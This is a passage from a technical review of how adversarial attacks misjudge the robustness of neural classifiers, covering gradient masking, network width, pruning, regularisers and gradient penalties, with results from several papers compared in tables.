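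Underconfidence did less damage but was harder to undo. That version's average confidence was 50.00007%, so the differences that an attack needs appear only in the seventh decimal place of the probability. Recalibration did not help, and Raina and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has trouble finding the right temperature because it lies in the narrow range between 0 and 1. The direct search worked but needed many more queries to the network. Training can also lower confidence. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) added label smoothing, which trains a network towards less certain labels, to one-step adversarial training. This raised the network's accuracy under PGD from 0% to about 75%.

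Masking can also arise without anyone deliberately setting an extreme temperature. Raina and colleagues found that normalising the gradients during training was enough to raise DeBERTa's average confidence on clean reviews from 97.08% to 99.96%. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.82% to 47.22%, but recalibration brought it down to 18.79%. Danskin's Descent Direction, a published adversarial training method, includes this normalisation step. When they adapted it for text, the network's accuracy under TextFooler was 56.54%, which would have made it one of the most robust in the comparison, but recalibration lowered this to 18.36%. Altered texts made for the standard network also lowered the accuracy, though by less than recalibration did, so testing with another network's altered texts can detect masking without measuring its extent.

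Training at a high temperature may have a real benefit. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa at a temperature of 200 and recalibrated it before the attacks. Compared with the same training at the usual temperature, this raised accuracy from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. They regard this as genuine robustness. The method resembles defensive distillation, which looked effective because of its large logits, but recalibration already corrects for those. However, the gain was measured with four attacks that search by trial and error, and recalibration fixes only one of the ways they can fail.

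## Width and pruning in ordinarily trained networks

Ordinary training keeps increasing the logit margins of images that a network already classifies correctly. Large networks can probably increase these margins more than small ones because they can fit their training images more closely, so a standard attack should miss more adversarial examples on large networks. Lee and Chandrakasan tested this by training one architecture at several widths and by removing weights step by step from a single large network.

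### Sixteen times the width

The width experiment uses their small CIFAR-10 network. At relative width 1, its four convolutional layers have 8, 8, 16 and 16 filters, and the first of its two fully connected layers has 128 units. They multiplied these numbers by up to 16. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so the parameter count rises from about 137,000 to about 34.6 million. They trained every version for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) with the same weight decay.

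Under standard PGD with an L2 budget of 1.0, the widest network kept 10.14 points more accuracy than the narrowest. Under PGD with the repairs for zero loss and kinks, at the same computing cost, the lead was 0.41 points. Writing O′ for the overestimation that remains under the repaired attack, the two measurements are

10.14 = (R₁₆ − R₁) + (O₁₆ − O₁)

0.41 = (R₁₆ − R₁) + (O′₁₆ − O′₁)

The networks are the same in both lines, so subtracting one from the other removes true robust accuracy:

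9.73 = (O₁₆ − O′₁₆) − (O₁ − O′₁)

The repairs therefore revealed 9.73 points more overestimation on the widest network than on the narrowest, which accounts for 96% of the widest network's apparent lead. The remaining 0.41 points may also contain some error.

Lee and Chandrakasan conclude only that the benefit of width "could have been overstated". The repairs changed the comparison most in this case, and less with other attacks.

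Their measurements of zero loss alone show how the error depends on width. They compared a network of width 4 with one of width 16, both without a regulariser, and recorded how many points of accuracy the repair for zero loss removed. They also tested the width-4 network with weight decay:

| Attack and budget | Width 4 | Width 4, weight decay | Width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L-infinity 4/255 | 8.71 | 4.48 | 19.48 |
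| FGSM, L-infinity 8/255 | 10.96 | 8.12 | 18.43 |
| PGD, L-infinity 4/255 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 4.51 |
| PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| PGD, L2 0.5 | 2.84 | 0.57 | 15.29 |
| PGD, L2 1.0 | 3.79 | 2.14 | 19.62 |

The repair reduced measured robustness more for the wide network in all twelve combinations of attack and budget tested, including the six not shown here. Each figure is a lower bound on how much robustness was overestimated.

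In the last row, the width-4 network without weight decay fell from 3.82% to 0.03%, so nearly all of its measured robustness was an error. The repair removed 19.62 points from the wide network's accuracy, so that network must have scored at least 19.62% under the standard attack. Its lead under that attack was therefore 15.80 points plus whatever accuracy it kept after the repair, and only the accuracy it kept can be real. These two networks had no weight decay, unlike those in the main width experiment, so the 19.62 points cannot be used directly in the calculation above. They do show that the overestimation can be even larger without weight decay than it was in that experiment.

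### The Carlini-Wagner result

If zero loss is the cause, wide networks should not have the same advantage against an attack that works on the logits. That would explain the 2019 result of *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, in which wider networks did better against FGSM and PGD but worse against the Carlini-Wagner attack. The experiments used a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, widened by various factors, on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They measured the share of correctly classified images that stayed correctly classified under attack, which largely removes wide networks' advantage on clean images.

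The paper attributes its results to wider networks having smaller gradients, but smaller gradients alone would not weaken FGSM or PGD. Zero loss would explain both the smaller gradients and the attack results, although the paper did not test for it.

A further experiment by Lee and Chandrakasan supports this reading. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on two width-4 networks, one with weight decay and one without. The attack succeeded on every image with its usual objective, which compares logits. When they replaced that objective with one based on cross-entropy, the success rate fell to 93.41% with weight decay and 88.62% without. The images on which it failed had a cross-entropy loss of zero.

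The 2019 paper goes further and concludes that capacity brings no real robustness, but its evidence does not establish this. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and the paper states no limit on the perturbation's size. Without a limit, some perturbation will change the class of almost any image, so the success rate mostly reflects how well the search ran. Fooling a more robust network would require larger perturbations. If the attack had to change images twice as much to fool a wide network, that network would be more robust even if the attack's success rate were the same or higher.

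### Other architectures and datasets

On CIFAR-10, Lee and Chandrakasan repeated the width comparison with batch normalisation and with a 28-layer wide residual network. The repairs again reduced the wider networks' advantage.

On SVHN the pattern was weaker and sometimes reversed. Small and large networks differed in accuracy by about 6 points, compared with about 25 on CIFAR-10. Wide networks often did worse than narrow ones, for example under FGSM at width 16 with batch normalisation, and in such cases the repairs could increase the difference. This is consistent with an overestimate that grows with width, since correcting it would put a wide network that is already behind further behind. But it also means that standard attacks do not always make wide networks look better than narrow ones.

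On TinyImageNet, wide versions of an 11-layer VGG network, with or without batch normalisation, did better under standard attacks, and the repairs reduced their lead, as on CIFAR-10. Width made no significant difference for a 50-layer wide residual network. The architecture may explain this difference, but the training also differed, since the residual network was trained with weight decay and the VGG networks had no regulariser. Weight decay limits logit margins, so it could have removed the false advantage before any repair. Training both architectures with and without weight decay would show which explanation is right.

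### Attacks made on another network

An attacker can also get round zero loss on the target by computing the perturbation on another network, the surrogate. Lee and Chandrakasan did this between small CIFAR-10 networks of five widths, all with weight decay, using PGD with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The table gives each target's accuracy, in per cent, when the attack on the surrogate included a repair for zero loss:

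| Surrogate | Target width 1 | Width 2 | Width 4 | Width 8 | Width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1 | – | 46.05 | 56.30 | 59.29 | 57.11 |
| Width 2 | 34.67 | – | 42.28 | 44.17 | 44.26 |
| Width 4 | 35.55 | 32.51 | – | 33.48 | 34.42 |
| Width 8 | 33.40 | 29.04 | 28.33 | – | 25.26 |
| Width 16 | 27.36 | 26.55 | 26.26 | 22.53 | – |

With the narrowest network as surrogate, width seems to help considerably: the widest target kept 57.11% and the width-2 target 46.05%. With a wide surrogate, the advantage disappears. Under the most damaging surrogate for each target, the narrowest network kept 27.36% and the widest 25.26%. All these figures are loose upper bounds, because a transferred perturbation is usually much weaker than one computed on the target. Even so, they show no sign of the large advantage for width found with standard attacks.

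These results also conflict with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which reports that perturbations transfer less well between networks as capacity grows. In this table, perturbations transferred best between the two widest networks. The two papers use different architectures and training, so the effect of capacity on transfer may depend on either.

### The floor effect

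The fall from 10.14 points to 0.41 is easy to misread as proof that width does nothing. For each test image, let d be the length of the smallest perturbation that makes a network misclassify it, with d = 0 if the network is already wrong. True robust accuracy at a budget ε is then

R(ε) = the share of images with d > ε

With no perturbation allowed, the difference in R between two networks is their difference in clean accuracy. With a very large budget, R is zero for both, so the difference is also zero. If width increases d, the benefit can appear only at budgets between these extremes. Comparing two networks at a budget where both are close to 0% produces a floor effect, in which the difference is near zero whether or not one network is more robust at smaller budgets.

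An L2 budget of 1.0 is almost certainly too large for comparing these networks. In the Carlini-Wagner experiment above, the average perturbation needed to fool a width-4 network was 0.188 without weight decay and 0.214 with it, about a fifth of the budget. Even if a much wider network doubled all these distances, the average would still be only about 0.4. Nearly every image would have an adversarial example within the budget, and the repaired attack would show almost no difference between the two networks.

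The experiment shows that standard PGD showed an advantage of about ten points where there was almost none, and that neither network has useful robustness at this budget. It did not measure the effect of width at smaller budgets. Even at an L2 budget of 0.5, the one *RobustBench* uses, the unregularised width-4 network's robust accuracy was close to zero, at 3.83%, after the repair for zero loss. Lee and Chandrakasan also found that the overestimation grew with the budget. Smaller budgets would therefore have made the comparison less biased and more informative.

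The size of the error also depends on the baseline. These experiments come from a single preprint, whose baseline PGD takes only nine steps from each start. A hundred steps might have closed part of the gap without any repair. The 10.14 points are best read as the error a short attack can produce. That error still matters because many comparisons of large networks use short attacks to save computing time.

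### Pruning a large network

Pruning removes the weights that matter least to a trained network, usually to make it smaller and reduce the compute it needs. It tests capacity differently because all the networks compared come from the same original network. Lee and Chandrakasan started with a 28-layer wide residual network at relative width 10, trained on CIFAR-10. In each round, they removed the 25% of remaining convolutional weights with the smallest values and trained the rest for another 10 epochs. After nine rounds, 7.5% of them were left. They ran the procedure once with weight decay and once without, and attacked the networks using PGD with an L2 budget.

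Under the repaired attack, pruning lowered adversarial accuracy by less than 1 point in the network trained without weight decay and raised it by less than 0.4 points in the network trained with it. Under the standard attack, the fall was more than 25 points and the rise was 3.5 points, which suggested that pruning severely harms robustness without weight decay and improves it with weight decay.

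The two errors had different causes. Without weight decay, the original network had large margins, and the standard attack failed on many images because the loss was zero. This happened less often with the pruned networks, so their accuracy seemed to drop. With weight decay, each round of pruning added 10 epochs of training under the penalty, about 90 in all. This had the same effect as excessive weight decay, and PGD needed more steps to succeed on the sparser networks. Starting PGD in a direction of high curvature removed most of the resulting false gain in accuracy.

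This is good evidence that a standard attack can get even the direction of an effect wrong. It is weaker evidence that pruning leaves robustness unchanged, because the floor effect probably applies here too. A narrower version of the same architecture, without a regulariser, kept 0.83% accuracy under the repaired attack at an L2 budget of 0.3 and 0.01% at 0.5. If the large network's accuracy was also close to zero, pruning could have lowered it by less than a point, even if it did much more harm at smaller budgets. The pruned network was also trained for 90 extra epochs. Training the unpruned network for the same extra epochs would separate the effect of pruning from that of longer training.

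### A contrary result at smaller budgets

Chen, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, tested whether failed attacks explained the conflicting findings on size, and concluded that larger networks really are more robust. They trained convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST and residual networks on CIFAR-10, using only clean images. They trained each architecture at ten sizes, from well below the capacity needed to fit the training data perfectly to well above it. A network with more than this capacity is called over-parameterised.

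They attacked every network at five L2 budgets and plotted the error rate against the budget. The larger networks had lower error rates under PGD with 100 steps in all three architectures, and the trend was the same under AutoAttack. They also ran six automatic checks for known ways a gradient attack can fail, and none detected a failure.

AutoAttack provides better evidence than PGD here. Whether PGD's step size of 0.001 was adequate depends on how it was applied. The paper's formula changes every pixel value by 0.001, which on a CIFAR-10 image is a step with an L2 length of about 0.055. A hundred such steps are enough for every CIFAR-10 budget and all but the largest MNIST one. If the software instead gave each step an L2 length of 0.001, as L2 attacks usually do, 100 steps could cover at most 0.1, and 12 of the 15 budgets are larger than that. AutoAttack sets its own step sizes, and because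 it does not rely on cross-entropy gradients alone, zero loss seems unlikely to explain the whole trend.

The two papers differ in almost everything except their question:

| | Lee and Chandrakasan | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10 for the main result | MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Training images | 45,000 | 3,000 for MNIST, 20,000 for CIFAR-10 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 1,000 for each dataset |
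| L2 budgets | 1.0 for the main result | 0.3 to 3.0 and 0.1 to 1.5 for the two MNIST networks, 0.01 to 0.30 for CIFAR-10 |
| Strongest attack | Repaired PGD, 45 gradient computations per image | AutoAttack |
| Effect of greater width | 10.14 points, 0.41 after repair | Lower error rates, shown as curves |

The difference in attack budgets alone could explain the disagreement on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues used budgets of up to 0.30 there, which is about where an ordinary network's accuracy gets close to zero, judging by the residual network's figures above. They compared networks in the range where a difference can appear, while the 0.41-point result comes from a budget far above that range. Both papers would be right if wide networks kept more accuracy than narrow ones at a budget of 0.1 but none at 1.0.

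There are other possible explanations. Chen and colleagues count images that a network misclassifies even without an attack as errors, and their larger networks made fewer such mistakes, so the curves at a budget of 0.01 must largely reflect clean accuracy. They also say that robustness kept improving at sizes where clean accuracy had stopped improving. This observation is more important, but they base it on the curves and give no numbers. The small training sets may also matter. Three thousand images are a twentieth of the MNIST training set, and a benefit of size that appears with so few examples may shrink with more. The test sets are also small. With 1,000 images and an error rate of 50%, the margin of error for a single network is about 3 percentage points either way, so the curves can show large differences between sizes but not small ones.

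One experiment could settle most of this. It would train the same networks at widths 1 to 16 on all of CIFAR-10, with and without weight decay and with several runs of each, then attack them with AutoAttack at L2 budgets from 0.01 to 1.0. It would report accuracy only on the images that each network classifies correctly without an attack. If the budgets explain the conflict, the curves for narrow and wide networks should separate at small budgets and meet again well before 1.0. If the curves stay together at every budget, the advantage that Chen and colleagues found came from clean accuracy or from the small training sets. Reporting the median length of the smallest successful perturbation would avoid the floor effect, because the median keeps rising with robustness regardless of the budget chosen.

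For now, Chen and colleagues' results are moderate evidence that, among ordinarily trained networks, larger ones resist very small L2 perturbations better. The results do not extend to the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, where the corrected robust accuracy of ordinary networks is a few per cent at most.

### Trends across many networks

Two other papers relate robustness to the number of parameters across different networks. Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, set out to replicate the 2017 capacity experiments on a wider range of networks. He trained 26 small convolutional networks, with about 10,000 to 1 million parameters, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (images of clothing). He trained each network five times on clean images and averaged the results to reduce the effect of lucky runs. He attacked the networks with FGSM and 20-step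 PGD under L-infinity budgets.

Performance rose roughly in line with the number of parameters and then levelled off, and some larger networks did worse than smaller ones. But performance was measured as the average of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, so a network that goes from 60% to 70% on clean images while staying at 0% under attack rises from 30% to 35% with no gain in robustness. Borji noticed this problem and divided each network's results by its clean accuracy, which weakened the trend but did not remove it.

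The replication cannot show whether the remaining trend is real, because it uses the same kinds of attack as the original and does not test whether they failed. If zero loss inflated the scores of large networks in 2017, it could have done so here too. The inflation may be smaller than in networks trained for 100 epochs, because the replication trained for only 10 or 15, which gives margins less time to grow. Running AutoAttack on the same 26 networks would take little compute and would help show whether their scores are inflated. The networks also differed in filter size, pooling and filter spacing, so the number of parameters was not the only thing that changed.

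Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, worked at a much larger scale. They tested 36 image models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, on a task with 1,000 classes. Their attack success rate is the percentage of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. Averaged over six categories of attack, it followed

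success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

A model with ten times as many parameters had a success rate about 13 points lower. Larger models had usually trained on more images (the correlation was 0.59), so model size and data were also fitted together. This gave a coefficient of 12.53 points per tenfold increase for model size and only 0.46 for data.

All six categories use images that were chosen or altered without searching for inputs that fool the model under test. One changes hue, saturation, contrast or brightness by a random amount. Two overlay a geometric pattern of fixed design and opacity. Another cuts out the main object and puts it on a black or noisy background. The last two are existing test sets, one of images with noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions, and one of paintings, sketches and other renditions of the same objects. Apart from the random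 amounts in the first category, the changes are the same for every model.

Zero loss cannot distort these results, since no attack computes a gradient. But the results don't measure adversarial robustness as defined by a perturbation budget. A model can handle random noise and blur well and still fail on a tiny perturbation computed for it. The formula describes only these 36 models, so the success rate of zero that it reaches at about 35 billion parameters is not a reliable forecast.

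The models differ in architecture and training method as well as size, so comparisons within a family are more informative. DINOv2 is a family of four models, with 23 million to 1.14 billion parameters, all trained without labels on the same 142 million images. Success rates fell as these models grew, and the largest had the lowest rate of all 36 models, at 10.3%. This is reasonable evidence that larger models are more robust to ordinary changes to an image. Zimmerli and colleagues leave the question of whether the trend holds under gradient-based attacks to future work.

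## Regularisers in ordinary training

Greater width weakens standard attacks mainly by letting logit margins grow. Regularisers act on the weights and gradients that determine those margins, so they can also change how well an attack works without changing how robust the network is. A regulariser that keeps margins small can look harmful because the attack works properly on the regularised network but fails on the unregularised one.

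### What each method penalises

In the formulas below, L is the cross-entropy loss, Wᵢ is the weight matrix of layer i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weight decay adds the sum of all squared weights to the loss:

L + λ Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖²

Shrinking every weight of a simple ReLU network makes its outputs less sensitive to changes in the image, but as Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) point out in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, it only rescales the logits, as a softmax temperature does, and changes no decision. Any real benefit has to come through training. With smaller logits, correctly classified images still contribute to the loss, so training can keep moving the decision boundary away from them. Smaller logits also make zero loss less common, although excessive weight decay makes PGD need more steps.

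Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value σ(Wᵢ), the greatest factor by which that layer can stretch its input:

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ / σ(Wᵢ)

Orthonormal regularisation pushes all the singular values towards 1:

L + λ Σᵢ ‖WᵢᵀWᵢ − I‖²

Both methods aim to limit the network's Lipschitz constant K, the largest ratio between a change in the logits and the change in the image that causes it. Limiting K can guarantee robustness to small perturbations. The logits must move by an L2 distance of at least m/√2 to close a margin m, so no perturbation with an L2 length below m/(√2·K) can change the decision. This guarantee depends on the ratio m/K, however, and enlarging the final layer's weights raises m and K together. Lee and Chandrakasan left the final layer out of spectral normalisation in their experiments, so the logits could still grow large enough to cause zero loss.

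The remaining two methods penalise gradients with respect to the image. Input-gradient regularisation uses the gradient of the loss, and Jacobian regularisation uses the gradients of all the logits:

L + λ Σⱼ (∂L/∂xⱼ)²

L + λ √( Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ)² )

A small perturbation should hardly raise the loss if the loss has a small gradient. This gradient is a sum over the wrong classes, each weighted by its probability. Training can reduce it by making the logits less sensitive to the image, which makes the network more robust, or by driving those probabilities and the loss towards zero, which does not. The Jacobian penalty contains no probabilities, so lowering them does not reduce it. A network can still reduce the penalty by shrinking all its logits, but this does not make it more robust because the margins shrink too.

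Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derived a condition that shows what else has to hold. Let m(x) be the amount by which the output for the correct class exceeds the largest other output. No perturbation within the budget ε changes the decision if

( m(x) − ω(ε) ) / ‖∇m(x)‖ ≥ ε

Here ω(ε) is the largest error, within the budget, from treating m as linear. The gradient is measured in the L1 norm for L-infinity budgets and in the L2 norm for L2 budgets. A small gradient therefore has to come with a large margin and a function that is close to linear. In a ReLU network, the loss can be flat at the image and rise steeply just beyond a kink. A penalty that flattens the loss only at the image could hide adversarial examples from the attack without removing them.

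### Rankings before and after the repairs

Lee and Chandrakasan trained a 28-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with each regulariser except the Jacobian penalty, and included an adversarially trained network for comparison. These are the accuracies in per cent at an L-infinity budget of 4/255:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | FGSM, repaired | PGD | PGD, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 91.65 | 21.90 | 5.94 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
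| Weight decay | 93.64 | 31.47 | 20.31 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Excessive weight decay | 91.52 | 47.83 | 36.46 | 1.85 | 0.63 |
| Spectral normalisation | 87.34 | 31.50 | 9.86 | 7.50 | 2.25 |
| Orthonormal | 93.47 | 27.19 | 13.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Input gradient | 89.75 | 24.93 | 23.18 | 12.80 | 12.79 |
| Adversarial training | 82.67 | 67.62 | 66.46 | 65.58 | 64.82 |

Spectral normalisation ranks third under standard FGSM. With the repairs, it loses more than two-thirds of its accuracy and falls to sixth, ahead of only the unregularised network. Input-gradient regularisation loses 1.75 points but rises from sixth to third, because the networks just above it lose much more.

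Under PGD, the best four methods keep their order: adversarial training, input-gradient regularisation, spectral normalisation and excessive weight decay. A ranking can thus survive the correction of one attack but not of another. The gaps between methods can still change when the order holds. Here, the lead of input-gradient regularisation over spectral normalisation nearly doubles, from 5.30 points to 10.54.

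The PGD ranking is the better guide because PGD gives tighter upper bounds on true robust accuracy. Even after the repair, FGSM is a weak attack. Excessive weight decay comes second under it with 36.46%, but PGD shows that its true robust accuracy is at most 0.63%.

Part of the change in ranking may also come from the extra attempts that the repaired version of plain FGSM gets. With a random start, both versions get the same number of attempts, and the repairs did not change the ranking of the seven networks. They lowered accuracy from 40.79% to 31.67% for spectral normalisation and from 53.03% to 52.14% for input-gradient regularisation.

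PGD rankings are not always so stable. With an L2 budget of 0.5, repairing PGD reduced measured robust accuracy from 21.47% to 0.01% for the unregularised network, from 0.07% to 0.02% for weight decay, from 21.52% to 4.45% for spectral normalisation, and from 19.55% to 19.51% for the input-gradient penalty. The unregularised network's apparent robustness was almost entirely an error. Weight decay had probably kept the margins small enough for the standard attack to work. A researcher using only standard PGD would have wrongly concluded that weight decay destroys robustness and that the gradient penalty slightly reduces it.

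Several of the networks in the table have accuracy so close to 0% under PGD that a floor effect could hide real differences between them. At 2/255, accuracy under repaired PGD was 1.23% without a regulariser, 2.00% with weight decay, 2.40% with orthonormal regularisation, 23.50% with spectral normalisation and 48.93% with the input-gradient penalty. The last two gains are large, and repairing the attack had lowered those networks' accuracy by only 2.12 and 0.21 points. Attacks computed on other networks also gave no sign of masking in the input-gradient network. At 4/255, its accuracy was 70.76% under the most damaging of these attacks, far above the 12.79% under direct attack.

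### Other architectures and datasets

The size of the error depends on the architecture and the data as well as the regulariser. The next table gives accuracy under PGD before and after the repairs. The budget is 4/255, except on TinyImageNet, where it is 2/255.

| Training | Small network, CIFAR-10 | Small network with batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 28-layer residual, SVHN | 50-layer residual, TinyImageNet |
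|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 2.55 → 1.58 | 6.26 → 0.07 | 4.06 → 3.65 | 8.50 → 5.30 |
| Weight decay | 3.40 → 3.08 | 0.13 → 0.01 | 8.71 → 7.31 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Excessive weight decay | 3.29 → 3.20 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 13.86 → 12.14 | 2.06 → 1.84 |
| Spectral normalisation | 13.32 → 13.20 | – | 22.05 → 21.97 | – |
| Orthonormal | 5.12 → 5.21 | 0.07 → 0.06 | 5.78 → 4.87 | – |
| Input gradient | 14.91 → 14.84 | 15.02 → 15.00 | 35.49 → 35.13 | 12.94 → 6.68 and 14.52 → 8.66 |

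Spectral normalisation lost most of its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 residual network but almost none on the small network, where it nearly matched the gradient penalty. This is possibly because Lee and Chandrakasan did not normalise the convolutions in the residual connections, so the residual network's Lipschitz constant was less tightly controlled. But the same residual architecture lost only 0.08 points on SVHN, so the data must matter too.

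The gradient penalty held up in every CIFAR-10 and SVHN test but not on TinyImageNet. Lee and Chandrakasan call it Jacobian regularisation there, although their results list it as the input-gradient penalty. The repairs removed 6.26 points at λ = 0.01 and 5.86 at λ = 0.05. The unregularised network also lost 3.20 points, so the penalty's apparent benefit fell from 4.44 points to 1.38 at the lower strength and from 6.02 to 3.36 at the higher one. On CIFAR-10 they used λ = 1. Values of λ are hard to compare between datasets with different image sizes and numbers of classes, but a weak penalty may let training reduce the gradient by enlarging the margins. Training the TinyImageNet network with stronger penalties would test this.

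Weight decay has no consistent effect in these results. It doubles accuracy on SVHN, and the gain remains after the repairs. The TinyImageNet network trained with weight decay is far less accurate than the unregularised one even after the repairs, though some of that difference may be error that they did not remove.

### Testing for masking directly

The repaired attack corrects only known failures, so an independent check on gradient penalties is useful. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022), an unfinished preprint, proposes metrics for the extent of gradient masking and tries them on CIFAR-10 networks, including three trained with Jacobian regularisation.

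Two metrics worked best. One is the cosine similarity between the perturbations that FGSM and 10-step PGD produce for the same image. It is close to 1 if the gradient at the image already points where PGD ends up, and close to 0 if the two directions are unrelated. The other, PGD collinearity, compares the perturbations from consecutive PGD steps and is low if the attack keeps changing direction. The table shows both metrics next to accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

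| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ResNet-18 | 97.5 | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0 | 0.0 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Jacobian, λ = 0.1 | 77.5 | 4.0 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Jacobian, λ = 0.5 | 71.0 | 6.0 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Jacobian, λ = 1 | 63.5 | 10.0 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 66.0 | 27.5 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

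The gradient-clipping network, whose training limits the size of each weight update, is a case of masking. Its accuracy was 54.0% under FGSM and 11.5% under PGD, but 0% under AutoAttack. The Jacobian-regularised networks look much more like the adversarially trained one, and they pass the usual checks for masking. Their accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows and reaches 0% under PGD with an unlimited budget. PGD also lowers their accuracy more than SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs.

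The metrics need careful interpretation, because the ordinary network scores lowest on both even though PGD reduces its accuracy to 0%. A low score means that the gradient changes direction quickly near the image, which makes FGSM fail but not necessarily PGD. The AutoAttack results are stronger evidence, and they suggest that the robustness is real but small and comes with a large loss of clean accuracy. With λ = 1, the network classifies 63.5% of images correctly when they are clean and 10.0% under attack, and adversarial training gives higher accuracy on both. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests a test set of about 200 images, so an accuracy of 10% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

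Gomes also tested CURE, a published defence that penalises the curvature of the loss, which addresses the linearity condition in Finlay and Oberman's bound. With CURE, accuracy was 33.5% under AutoAttack and 77.5% on clean images, a much better trade-off than with the Jacobian penalty.

### Weight decay as an alternative to adversarial training

Galloway and colleagues made a bolder claim for weight decay, that it "appears superior to adversarial training". Their argument starts from a linear classifier with two classes. Let t be an image's distance from the decision boundary, positive if the classification is correct, and w the weights. The loss is

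log( 1 + exp(−‖w‖ · t) )

Weight decay reduces ‖w‖, which flattens this curve so that images further from the boundary also influence training. Adversarial training with an L2 budget replaces t with t − ε, which shifts every image towards the wrong side of the boundary. If ε is larger than most of the distances, most shifted images lie on the wrong side and training becomes unstable. Increasing weight decay doesn't cause this instability, although too much makes the classifier underfit.

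Galloway and colleagues first tested the argument on a linear classifier that separates handwritten threes from sevens. FGSM is the strongest possible L-infinity attack on a linear classifier, so it does not overestimate robustness here. At a budget of 0.25, a well-known earlier result was a 99% error rate. Their classifier, with weight decay and starting weights equal to the difference between the average three and the average seven, had a 59% error rate. On this measure, which both approaches target, their adversarially trained version did much better, with an error rate of about 29% and roughly equal accuracy on clean images. They give more weight to a different attack, which sets a few chosen pixels to their maximum and quickly defeats the adversarially trained classifier.

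On CIFAR-10, one study compared a four-layer network trained with weight decay against the adversarially trained wide residual network of Mądry and colleagues, which has about 250 times as many parameters. Under 20-step PGD, the large network was more accurate up to a budget of about 40/255, five times the usual 8/255, and the small network was more accurate beyond that. The attack took steps of 2/255, so it could move each pixel value by at most 40/255 from its random start. This is too short for budgets above the crossover, so the ranking there is unreliable.

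The small network did best when the researchers swapped pixels at random. With 26% of pixels swapped, it was 63.1% accurate, compared with 31.7% for the large one. Because nobody searched for the most damaging swaps, this shows tolerance of noise. Under JSMA, a gradient attack that makes large changes to a few pixel values, the two networks were nearly equal in the larger test. The attack succeeded 26.9% of the time on the small network and 28.4% on the large one.

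The CIFAR-10 comparison cannot separate the effect of weight decay from that of adversarial training, because the networks differ greatly in size and architecture and the small one apparently also trained on PGD examples after its first 50 epochs. Comparing the small network with the same network trained without weight decay isolates the effect better. In that comparison, weight decay usually added 3 to 6 points under PGD at budgets below 16/255. This is a reason to combine weight decay with adversarial training, but it doesn't support replacing adversarial training.

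### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

Of the regularisers compared here, the input-gradient penalty has the best record under repaired attacks, so its performance on large images matters most. Finlay and Oberman reported in 2019 that it was competitive with adversarial training and did not mask gradients, based on attacks without gradients and on estimated bounds. They also made it cheap enough for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. Instead of differentiating the gradient itself, they measured how much the loss rises over a short step h in the gradient's direction d:

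‖∇L‖² ≈ ( ( L(x + h·d) − L(x) ) / h )²

These results predate AutoAttack, and later researchers were not convinced. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, judged that no earlier gradient penalty had been competitive on ImageNet. They then produced one that nearly was, with the loss

0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇L‖₁

where σ is a constant that adjusts for the scaling of pixel values. The L1 norm follows from the L-infinity budget: if the loss were linear, the most that an attacker could raise it is ε‖∇L‖₁. The penalty therefore approximates adversarial training without computing any adversarial examples.

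They applied it to a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, and tested it with AutoAttack. Both robust networks started from the same kind of ordinarily pretrained network. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial training, 3-step PGD | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

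At the standard budget, training with the penalty scores 4.54 points lower than adversarial training, but each batch takes 1.85 seconds instead of 2.94. The smaller gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 may make the penalty look better than it is, since the adversarial training used a budget of 4/255 throughout. Zero loss is unlikely to explain the score of 51.58% under AutoAttack.

The result depends on smooth activation functions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a 50-layer residual network with GELU, a similar function without a kink, and the penalty performed about as well as adversarial training. With ReLU and the same training settings, clean accuracy collapsed and robustness barely improved. This fits Finlay and Oberman's condition, because the gradient at an image predicts the loss across the perturbation budget only if the loss is close to linear there. The dependence on smoothness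 may also explain why earlier penalties, mostly tested on ReLU networks, did worse.

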